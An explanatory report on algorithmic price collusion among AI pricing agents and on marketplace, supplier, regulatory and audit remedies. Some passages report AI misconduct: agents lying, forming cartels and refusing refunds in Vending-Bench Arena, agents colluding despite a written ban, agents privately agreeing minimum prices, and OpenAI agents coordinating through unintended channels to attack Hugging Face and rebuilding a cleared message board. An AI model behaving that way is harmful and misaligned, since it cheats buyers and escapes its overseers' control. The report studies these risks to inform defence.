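Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied whether a marketplace can lower prices by steering buyers towards sellers that cut them. In the strictest form of their simpler rule, each buyer sees only the cheapest seller. Sellers can still collude under this rule by all charging the same high price. The marketplace then shows one of them at random, so each gets its share of buyers over time. A seller that undercuts the others wins every buyer for only one round, so two sellers can sustain the high price at any discount factor above a half.

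Their second rule rewards the undercutter for longer. The marketplace:

1. shows only the cheapest seller in the first round and gives it an advantage in the next;
2. keeps showing that seller as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin;
3. if either condition fails, gives the place and the advantage to whichever seller is then cheapest.

Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of 1 split 100 buyers at a price of 2, so each earns 50 a round. Neither can price below cost, and the margin by which a rival must undercut a seller to displace it is 0.60. If one seller cuts its price to 1.99, it wins all the buyers and earns 99 that round. It can then charge 1.60 and earn 60 in every later round, because a rival would have to charge less than 1 to displace it. That is more than the 50 it earned in the cartel, so undercutting is profitable however patient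 the sellers are. With a margin of 0.40, it could secure only 40 a round, and patient sellers might keep the high price.

In a working paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. They set the discount factor to 0.95 and ran each setting 1,000 times. The table compares the results with those from a marketplace that shows both sellers to everyone. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

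| Products | Rule | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly different | Cheapest seller only | −7% | −7% |
| Fairly different | Lasting advantage | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes | Cheapest seller only | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes | Lasting advantage | −15% | +75% |

When the products differed, the simpler rule lowered the price but left buyers worse off, because they no longer had a choice. The second rule also removed choice, but it lowered the price enough to make up for that.

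The figures for the second rule are the best Johnson and colleagues found, and come from showing one seller to 96 or 99 per cent of buyers and both sellers to the rest. When they applied the rule to every buyer, much of the gain disappeared. The hidden seller then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so its agent couldn't learn from its profits that a lower price would help. The rule worked much better when agents also kept track of which seller held the advantage, raising consumer surplus by up to 50 per cent with the fairly different products. A marketplace that wants low prices therefore has a practical reason to tell sellers how its ranking works.

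The results also depend on how the agents learn. With two sellers and fairly different products, the second rule helped buyers in 68 per cent of the combinations of learning settings that Johnson and colleagues tried. With three sellers, the second rule helped in 98 per cent of combinations and the simpler rule in none.

### Rules that the marketplace learns

*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find a rule for the marketplace. The rule sets a price ceiling and hides any seller who charges more. To score each candidate rule, the learning program let two Q-learning sellers adapt for 50,000 rounds and then measured consumer surplus over 30 more.

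The learned rules outperformed both of Johnson and colleagues' designs in this market. Sellers ended up charging about 1.24, the lowest price on their list that covered their cost of 1, and buyers could still choose between sellers. The ordinary competitive price is much higher, at 1.47. The list had only five prices, so the exact figure of 1.24 means little.

A fixed price ceiling failed completely when sellers' costs rose to 1.38 or 1.67. Sellers who covered their costs were priced above the ceiling, so buyers were shown no sellers. Brero and colleagues partly solved this by letting the ceiling depend on the prices sellers quoted and by mixing random prices into the scoring during training. The resulting rule was lenient enough to let higher-cost sellers trade, and it still substantially reduced collusion at the original cost. Any real marketplace would face the same difficulty, because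 it sees every seller's price but not its costs and needs one rule that suits them all. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) also takes up this problem.

### Information and timing

A marketplace can also change what agents know about each other. Hiding past prices would make undercutting harder to punish, but buyers need to see current prices, and a seller's agent can see them too by visiting the site. Giving sellers more information can leave buyers worse off. Hickok (2024) studies a platform that knows more about demand than its sellers and recommends prices to them. In simulations where the sellers used pricing algorithms, the recommendations cut average consumer surplus by 31 per cent.

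Collusion among sellers' agents can lead to lower prices when the sellers also bid for advertising space, according to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025). The agents can learn to keep bids low together, which saves the sellers money. Publishing the winning bids made this collusion slightly stronger but hardly affected the platform's revenue.

Making every seller reprice more slowly achieves little, since even sellers that reprice monthly can be patient enough to keep prices high. A more effective rule would let a price cut take effect at once but delay rivals' matching cuts. In the two-seller price game with a discount factor of 0.9, the delay would have to last six rounds, the same length as Gal's proposed price freeze. Buyers would lose something because the rule would also delay honest price cuts.

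### What the marketplace earns

A marketplace may not benefit from lower prices. Suppose buyers want 10 − p units at price p and each unit costs a seller 6. Colluding sellers charge 8, sell 2 units, take in 16 and make a profit of 4. At a price equal to cost, they sell 4 units, take in 24 and make no profit. The marketplace earns more at the low price if it charges a fee per sale or takes a percentage of revenue, but more at the high price if it takes a share of profits. If the unit cost is 3 instead, sellers take in 22.75 at the collusive price of 6.50 and 21 at cost, so a marketplace paid a percentage of revenue would earn slightly more from collusion.

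Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces*, found this pattern in simulations where the marketplace's ranking program learned to maximise the marketplace's profit. Without being told to, the program helped sellers collude by making the punishment for undercutting harsher when the marketplace charged a fee on profits, and softened the punishment when it charged a fee per sale, and prices fell.

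Amazon's marketplace mainly charges sellers a percentage of revenue, with some fees per unit. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, their rules reduced revenue per shopper, so a marketplace on commission would earn less unless low prices attracted enough extra shoppers. They calculated that if it applied the second rule to 70 per cent of buyers, each 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus would have to bring in about 0.3 per cent more shoppers when products are close substitutes, and 2 per cent more when they are fairly different. The 2 per cent increase seems unlikely.

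A marketplace that also sells its own goods has a further conflict of interest. In Courthoud's simulations, such a marketplace induced high prices whatever fee it charged, and took most of the profit. It hid the independent seller whenever that seller strayed from the marketplace's preferred prices. The hiding stopped once the seller had learned to keep to those prices, so a later inspection would have found no discrimination. Courthoud's proposed remedy, running the two businesses separately, worked fully only with a fee on profits.

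When buyers also use agents, a marketplace can profit from those agents' weaknesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated AI shopping agents with measured biases, for example in how they respond to a product's position. The platform's ranking determined which products got favourable positions, and sellers' tactics determined how many agents bought them. The platform and sellers had no agreement, yet their combined harm was more than double what the two would have caused separately. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) added a recommender system to a market of Q-learning sellers. Such a system can intensify or reduce collusion depending on how the platform configures it, according to Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire*.

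### A written ban and an enforced one

A marketplace could forbid collusion instead of changing its ranking. *Institutional AI* compared a ban in the agents' prompts with rules that a separate program enforced. It used Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and others, in which two firms each make two goods. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total output of that good. If the firms compete only once, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns 1,444. If they collude by dividing the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70, and each firm earns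 1,800. Either firm could earn another 200 by secretly making 20 units of its rival's good, so the division will last only if something deters them from doing this.

In *Institutional AI*, pairs of agents running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played this kind of game. Some pairs used the same model on both sides and others mixed models. Each of three regimes had 90 runs. In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, the prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked each round's output for signs of market division and applied published, escalating sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profits, then suspension. Firms could regain good standing, and each round's prompt included their current status.

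The study graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing how far the firms specialised, and how far one firm dominated each good, with the one-off equilibrium.

| | No restraint | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Enforcement reduced the average collusion grade in all six pairings, but the threat alone wasn't enough. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or sanction.

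According to *Institutional AI*, deterring collusion requires that the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size be at least the gain from colluding. With Lin's numbers, dividing the market is worth 356 a round to each firm, so if the program catches it half the time, the sanction must cost at least 711. A first fine of 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, would fall just short, and a second fine of 1,350 would be more than enough.

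These results probably overstate how well the enforced rules worked. The program punished specialisation and concentration, and the study measured success by the same two things, so agents could have scored better by spreading their output without competing harder. Specialisation also isn't always bad, since it moves production of each good to the firm that makes it more cheaply. The fall in profits suggests that competition did increase, but the fines may account for some of that fall. According to the study, agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. It also tested only two firms at a time.

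A marketplace is nevertheless well placed to run such a system. It sees every sale, can deduct fines from what it pays out, and can suspend a seller without going to court. Sellers would need to accept those terms when they join, and they would need a way to appeal when the program mistakes an efficient specialist for a colluder.

### One update for many operators

A model supplier can switch many operators' agents at once with an update, so the operators don't have to trust each other to switch. In the hundred-agent protocol market, the rest follow once forty agents use protocol B. Suppose 45 of the agents run on one supplier's model, which chooses the protocol, and an overnight update makes it choose B. Users of B then earn 2.70 and users of A earn 2.20, so the other operators have a reason to move. If only 30 agents ran on the model, users of B would earn 1.80 and users of A 2.80, and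 the supplier's customers would demand the old behaviour back. Even with 45, those customers earned 4 the day before, so they earn less than before until enough of the others join them.

Suppliers have made sweeping changes quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and users didn't have to do anything. Suppliers can also retire a model, which sets a date by which every operator using it must switch. In April 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API on 14 July, which gave them three months' notice. OpenAI didn't make either change to dislodge a convention among agents.

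A closer case involves Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models playing it often lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic's training decision thus changed how the new model treated competing businesses, whoever deployed it. The improvement may not extend to tacit collusion, since an agent can decline to undercut its rivals without proposing a cartel.

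A supplier can also forbid price coordination in its terms of use and close the accounts of customers who break them. Such terms work best against operators who set out to fix prices, because an operator whose agent drifted to a high price on its own may not know about the violation.

The supplier's incentives are a greater obstacle. Operators stuck on a bad protocol would welcome an update that moved them all to a better one at once. But sellers whose agents keep prices high are also customers, and they could switch suppliers if an update made their agents undercut each other.

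### What an update doesn't reach

Operators often pin their agents to a dated version of a model to keep its behaviour from changing unexpectedly. If a supplier serves 60 of the 100 agents in the protocol market but half of those are pinned, an update reaches only 30, which is too few to dislodge the convention. The supplier can eventually retire the pinned version, but each operator will then choose when to switch before the deadline. The supplier can't force operators to stop using an open-weight model.

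A model update also does not change operators' prompts or the agents' memories. Fish and colleagues changed prices considerably by rewording a prompt, and Cahyono's agents took their habits from their records. A new model that reads an old record may therefore continue its predecessor's behavior.

Most markets will also contain agents from several suppliers, but this doesn't prevent collusion by itself. Mixed pairs of agents in *Institutional AI* colluded about as much as pairs running on one model. A supplier that fixes its own model changes only one side of a mixed pair. It may not know the pair exists, because it sees its own customers' requests but not the other agent's reasoning. A marketplace sees all the prices on its own site, but not what the same sellers charge elsewhere.

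### When one company runs all the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability coordinated through channels nobody had intended them to use and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined in. Anderson describes agents that cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, which resembles how a convention sustains itself.

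But one company ran all of them. About a week after the attack, once OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely attackers, it could stop them without persuading anyone else. It also would not lose customers to a rival whose agents continued. When a convention has spread across agents with hundreds of owners, no single owner can stop it alone.

OpenAI had trouble noticing the problem even though it owned the agents. It had turned off its monitoring for these tests. According to Anderson, it even cleared away the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another. A marketplace or supplier with the power to end a convention among other people's agents would also have to find it first, with less access to the agents' records.

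### Correlated failure and private power

Relying on a few companies to correct everyone's agents is also risky, because one mistake can reach all of those agents. Suppose the hundred agents have all moved to the better protocol, B, and each supplier's update has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly sending its agents back to A. The rest follow only if more than 60 return. If all hundred use one supplier, the chance of losing B is 2 per cent. If five suppliers serve twenty agents each and their updates fail independently, at least four updates must fail for B to be lost, and the chance of that is below one in a million.

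Real suppliers' models are unlikely to fail independently, because the suppliers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. Mixed and matching pairs also behaved similarly in *Institutional AI*, which suggests the same thing. Anderson warns that when something in a shared environment leads one copy of a model to misbehave, many other copies may do the same at once. He recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from another family. Releasing updates in stages would also limit the damage, but it would lose some of the sudden, simultaneous change that makes an update useful against a bad convention.

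The concern about private power is harder to answer. A ranking rule that can bring prices down to cost can also keep them high, and Courthoud's simulations suggest that a marketplace might keep prices high without anyone deciding to. Barring marketplaces from intervening wouldn't remove this power, because they have to list offers in some order, and every order favours somebody. Model suppliers also change their models for their own reasons, whether or not the changes affect a market.

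Publishing the rules would help outsiders check how a company uses this power. The enforcement program in *Institutional AI* could apply only sanctions listed in a public file, and it logged each one for later inspection. A marketplace could do the same with its ranking rules, and Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that this openness might also benefit buyers. But the independent seller in Courthoud's simulations obeyed under a threat that a log of the marketplace's recent decisions would not show. An auditor would have to test the ranking program with prices that sellers no longer dare to charge.

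## What competition authorities and legislators can do

A competition authority can demand records from a marketplace or model supplier, which could turn away an outside auditor. A court can order the company to change its software, but usually only after somebody has shown that it broke the law. That is hard to show when the harm is high prices, because US and EU law mainly forbid agreements between competitors, and high prices can arise without one.

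### The need for an agreement

Courts apply Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, only where competitors have made an agreement. Two petrol station owners who phone each other and settle on a price commit a crime. They break no law if each watches the other's sign and matches every cut, even though neither then bothers to cut again and the price may be just as high. In 1993 the Supreme Court called this matching "conscious parallelism" and said it was not in itself unlawful.

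EU law goes a little further by also forbidding "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of a full agreement. Telling a rival about planned prices can count as one. But since the 1970s the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do.

Courts have practical reasons for this tolerance. Honest sellers' prices also move together, for example when everyone's costs rise. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a 1988 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge. Breyer thought parallel high prices were undesirable but could not see how a court would order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. American courts therefore look for additional evidence that the firms did not act independently.

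A participant trap usually breaks no competition law. Operators stuck on an insecure protocol harm themselves, and an authority needs other grounds to step in, such as a dominant company blocking the alternative.

### Three routes to the same price

*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi) reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels subscribing to the same price-recommendation service were engaged only in conscious parallelism. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In May 2026, on different facts, a New Jersey judge let the state's claims against the rent-software company RealPage and most of the accused landlords proceed, because the state alleged that all but one of those landlords had largely handed over their pricing decisions (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). According to Mondaq,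 the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia list two other warning signs: the service pools competitors' confidential data, or a price rise would make sense for each firm only if it expected its rivals to follow.

Suppose the hotels run separate agents that agree on minimum prices by private message, as some agents did in Anthropic's pricing games. Employees who exchanged such messages would have formed a cartel. The law is less settled on whether an operator is liable when its agent does this without instructions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. In a 2016 case about a Lithuanian travel-booking system, the Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be presumed to have joined in a cap on discounts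 if they knew of the system's message announcing it and did not distance themselves from it. An operator that read its agent's messages and left the agent running would have similar difficulty denying that it took part.

Suppose each hotel trains its own agent on public prices, and the agents learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. According to Sethi, scholars have largely presumed that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit this, though they are only predicting what courts would decide. In a related case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. In 2024 a judge let the claim proceed, but treated the algorithm as one firm's own conduct, which is unlawful under the FTC's separate statute only if the firm had anticompetitive intent. A hotel whose agent arrived at high prices by trial and error may have had no such intent.

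### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's past use of such data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

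The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gives RealPage 180 days to make most of the changes. The main terms are:

1. RealPage may no longer use other landlords' confidential data when its software generates a recommendation, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack enough history of their own.
2. It may train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. Other landlords' rents may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after seeing an offer.
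3. It must retrain its models on data that meet these limits.
4. Any limit on how far a recommendation can move in a day must be the same for increases and decreases.
5. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations.

The RealPage settlement also provides for a monitor, whom the Department of Justice selects and the court approves. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

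The order changes the software of many competing landlords through their common supplier, so no landlord has to be the first to give up the old version. It doesn't reach landlords whose agents learn separately from public rents, and RealPage may still use public data such as asking rents. A model retrained on public data could in principle still arrive at high rents, though it would have much less information about the discounts rivals gave.

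Renters also sued RealPage and landlords, and in October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages for residents covered by those settlements (Koenig (2026), *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

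### California and New York

California's AB 325 applies to every industry. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from a state watchdog to petrol companies, reproduces its main provisions. A "common pricing algorithm" is any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law makes it illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommendation. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out independent action.

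The definition covers both public and confidential data, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. It might cover two shops whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's prices. But neither shop would have broken AB 325 without a conspiracy or coercion. According to the legislature's analysis, which the firm quotes, the law also doesn't affect businesses that use their own proprietary pricing tools.

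New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), covers only housing. Software performs a "coordinating function" under the law if it collects prices or similar data from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms to a landlord. Subsection 2 prohibits anyone from facilitating an agreement not to compete, including by supplying such software. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations, subsection 3 treats that as an unlawful agreement. A prosecutor would not have to show that landlords had communicated or that rents were high.

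Read literally, subsection 3 might cover a landlord's own agent that surveys public listings and suggests a rent. It therefore comes closest to reaching collusion that agents learn separately, but it would also cover an agent that used the same listings to undercut everybody. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing subsection 3, largely because it doesn't distinguish public from confidential data (Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026)). The judge treated rent recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects, and called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The attorney general has asked for reconsideration, which RealPage opposes.

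| Measure | What it restricts | Status in November 2026 | Reaches separately learned collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | One company's use of landlords' confidential data | Approved in May 2026 | No |
| California AB 325 | Shared algorithms used in a conspiracy or with coercion | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York, subsection 2 | Helping landlords agree not to compete | In force since December 2025 | No |
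| New York, subsection 3 | Setting rents on recommendations from software that combines landlords' data | Attorney general may not enforce it for now | Possibly |
| New Jersey FAIR Act | Paying a rent "coordinator", or helping owners to price in parallel | Takes effect in July 2027 | Probably not |

### Banning certain kinds of algorithm

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed forbidding pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not their operators have agreed on anything. One such property might be answering a rival's price cut with a cut so deep that it makes sense only as a punishment. Courts can examine a program for such properties in a way that they can't examine a manager's thinking.

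Hartline and colleagues discuss two ways of checking a program for forbidden properties. Experts could read its code, but this is expensive, might expose trade secrets, and reveals little about a neural network. An authority could instead feed the program simulated market data and watch how it responds. But the authority could try only a tiny share of possible situations, and a dishonest operator could hide the bad behaviour from the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, reduced their emissions when they detected an official test.

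Choosing the right property is also hard. A ban on answering an undercut with a price cut would have caught nearly all of the Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, although those agents may not have been punishing anybody. The same ban would miss most of the prompted language-model agents that Tran and Yu tested, which didn't retaliate. And price matching, which shoppers often like, could look much like punishment to an inspector.

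### Auditing for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a pricing algorithm from its sales records, without asking why it behaved as it did. Regret is the extra profit a seller would have earned by choosing differently if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The no-regret rule for a disruptive seller compares its earnings with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. The audit uses a stricter version called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the audit calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging another price in every round where it used that one.

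Suppose a seller can charge 6 or 8, and its records cover 200 rounds. The table gives the average number of units it sold, or would have sold, per round.

| | Sales at 6 | Sales at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds in which it charged 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 100 rounds in which it charged 6 | 9 | 6 |

1. If each unit costs the seller 2, it earned 36 a round in the first hundred rounds and could have earned 48 by charging 6. Its regret there is 12. In the second hundred, either price would have earned 36, so it has no regret. The average over all rounds is 6.
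2. The auditor may not know the seller's cost. If the cost is 4, both prices would have earned 24 in the first hundred rounds, so there is no regret. In the second hundred, the seller earned 18 and could have earned 24 by charging 8. The average regret is 3.
3. No other cost gives a lower figure. Charging 8 in the first hundred rounds makes sense only if the cost is at least 4, and charging 6 in the second hundred makes sense only if it is at most 2. If the audit allows a regret of less than 3, this seller fails whatever its cost.

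A seller could leave such a record by keeping its price high while its rival did the same, then cutting it deeply to punish the rival. A hotel that charges more on weekdays because demand is higher would pass, since each price is the best one for the days it applies to.

A seller can't normally observe what it would have sold at a price it didn't charge, so the audited program must occasionally try other prices at random and log how likely it was to choose each one. If it usually charges 8 but tries 6 in ten randomly chosen rounds, and sells 120 units in those rounds, the auditor can estimate sales at 6 as 12 a round. These trials cost the seller some profit, and the auditor needs enough of them to tell regret from luck.

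A cartel that keeps its prices steady can pass the test. If the seller had charged 8 throughout, with sales as in the first row, a claimed cost of 4 would explain the price even if the true cost was 2. Hartline and colleagues accept this, since the law on human sellers also leaves some collusion unpunished when nobody can prove what the sellers knew. In a 2025 follow-up, Hartline, Chang Wang and Chenhao Zhang suggested that an authority could limit the costs a seller may claim to those reasonable for its industry. Their revised test doesn't require the program to try every price. Where the data leave sales uncertain, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with those data.

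One seller's good behaviour may also not be enough to keep prices competitive. In 2024 Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and others showed that when one seller uses a no-regret rule and another optimises against it, prices can end up near the monopoly level even though neither seller threatens the other. An authority that audited only the first seller might find nothing wrong.

The audit also requires sellers to ignore possible retaliation by rivals, which Breyer thought a court could not order. It holds rivals' prices fixed, so a far-sighted seller that keeps its price high only because it fears retaliation can fail. Software makes such an order workable, since a firm can install a pricing rule that ignores retaliation and keep the data to prove it. But legislators would have to decide whether to forbid programs from keeping prices high to avoid retaliation, which courts allow people to do.

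### An argument that existing law is enough

Sethi thinks courts could act without new legislation. In Sethi's view, they have tolerated ordinary tacit collusion because they couldn't distinguish it from independent pricing or find a remedy short of setting prices themselves. But experts can test an algorithm, and a court can order a firm to remove a harmful feature while leaving it free to choose its prices. Adopting a collusive algorithm that the firm could have avoided should therefore be enough to turn tacit collusion into what Sethi calls a tacit agreement, which is unlawful.

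Sethi proposes three tests, depending on how companies set their prices. If programmers wrote the pricing rules, experts would look in the code for rules that reward high prices and punish low ones. If the algorithm learned its own strategy, they would run it in a simulated market and see whether it repeatedly settles on the same kind of strategy. If competitors share a service, the court would check whether their average price rises as more of them join.

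The test for shared services is the most practical, because it uses real prices. The German petrol study found such a pattern in markets with two or three stations. A court would still have to rule out other explanations, such as sellers adopting the service when demand was already growing.

The simulation test is less reliable because frozen Q-learning agents mostly stopped charging high prices when they met new partners. An agent that had colluded for years might therefore look almost competitive when tested with the laboratory's partner. To test a language-model agent, the experts would also need the operator's prompt and the agent's stored records. Sethi defines coordination by rewards and punishments, so the test would miss high prices that come from a model's rules of thumb.

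Courts would first have to accept the argument, and the decision in *Gibson* weighs against it for shared services. Others, including Harrington and a 2017 OECD report, have looked to the FTC's power over "unfair methods of competition" to fill the gap. Sethi replies that there is no gap, and that the same economic reasoning should apply under both laws.

### The French opinion on AI agents

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the whole market for AI agents in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the global market in May 2026. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France.

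The Autorité de la concurrence treats collusion briefly. *AI agents*, the press release on its opinion, reports that companies and institutions the authority consulted warned that agents might collude if they began to take part in price negotiations. The authority noted that it had already studied algorithmic collusion with its German counterpart, and it did not propose a new offence or a test for agents that learn to keep prices high.

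Its recommendations on standards are more detailed. It recommends open and transparent procedures, so that a dominant company, or a group that includes one, can't impose its own rules on everyone. It also says companies should let outside agents work with their services and let users move their data from one agent to another. Moving data would make it easier to switch agents, but wouldn't by itself help operators leave a bad protocol that all the agents use.

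The authority's opinion, which doesn't bind any company, recommends using existing powers fully, trying non-binding guidance before new rules, and making any new rules at EU level. Some existing powers can work quickly. The opinion cites the European Commission's recent interim measures against Meta, which aimed to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp before the case ended.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can also order firms to change their conduct if a market investigation finds that some feature of the market harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. This power suits learned collusion well because the authority would not have to find an agreement if pricing agents kept a market's prices high. Germany's authority gained a similar power in 2023, but the European Commission has no general equivalent.

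### When the repair needs an agreement

Operators who want to leave a bad protocol together may be competitors, but an agreement between them to switch on the same day is usually lawful. American courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harm. A restriction attached to a useful project can be lawful if the project reasonably needs it.

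Suppose rival delivery companies agree to replace an insecure message format on 1 March. They need to settle the new version, the date and how to test it, but they don't need to exchange customer lists or planned prices. If they also agreed to charge customers a 2 per cent security fee, that would be price-fixing, even if the upgrade cost that much.

A promise to refuse messages in the old format after 1 March is harder to judge. It may be the only way to finish the change, but it also shuts out any company that can't upgrade. It is much easier to justify if one insecure agent endangers the others, the new format is open to everyone on the same terms, and latecomers can get a temporary exemption. Safety can also be a pretext for excluding competitors. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic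 conduit out of a fire-safety code.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply with it. A binding commitment to switch would not meet the last condition. It could still be lawful, but the operators would have to justify it.

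American operators have less guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had included a "safety zone" for groups with no more than 20 per cent of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. In the hundred-agent protocol market, the rest of the agents follow only once 40 per cent have switched. If all the operators competed in one market with equal shares, a group large enough to succeed would have been twice the zone's limit. Operators from many industries could have stayed within the limit, since each might have only a small share of its own market.

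The agencies asked for comments in February 2026, including on algorithmic pricing, and were still working on a replacement in July. In their joint comment, the attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries and asked the agencies to make clear that a restriction isn't lawful merely because it accompanies a useful project.

AI companies face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, because some want to agree on limits to AI development. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior American official thought enforcers needed to hear more about such plans before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

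Most antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would suit the delivery companies, though it wouldn't stop a customer from suing them.

One expert warned against trying to balance safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected that defence. A security fix is easier to defend than a pact to delay products, because companies that install it can still compete on price and quality.

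Sellers can't legally agree with each other to lower high prices. If they all promised to retrain their agents to charge no more than 1.47, they would be fixing a maximum price, which American courts also condemn outright. Each seller has to lower its price on its own, or an authority has to order the change.

### Who can order a change, and how fast

| Remedy | Who orders it | Whom it binds | Typical speed |
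|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court, after an authority, state or private party sues | The defendants | Weeks or months if urgent, often years after a full trial |
| Consent decree | A court, after an authority and a company settle | The company that settled | 21 months from complaint to approval for RealPage |
| UK market investigation | The Competition and Markets Authority | Firms in the market, without proof of wrongdoing | Up to 18 months, or 24 if extended, plus time to carry out the remedy |
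| Sector rule | A legislature or regulator | Everyone in the sector | Nearly a year from signature to effect for New Jersey's rent law |
| General legislation | A legislature | Everyone within its territory | Under three months from signature to effect for AB 325, after the time needed to pass it |

A consent decree suits a shared pricing service because one order can change the software that many competitors use. With separately trained agents, an authority would need a decree for each seller, and no seller has to sign one. The Justice Department's case against RealPage also produced separate proposed judgments with three landlords, Cortland, Greystar and LivCor (*U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*). A market investigation could cover all the sellers at once, and it is a more natural source of authority for unusual remedies such as a price freeze or a subsidised disruptor.

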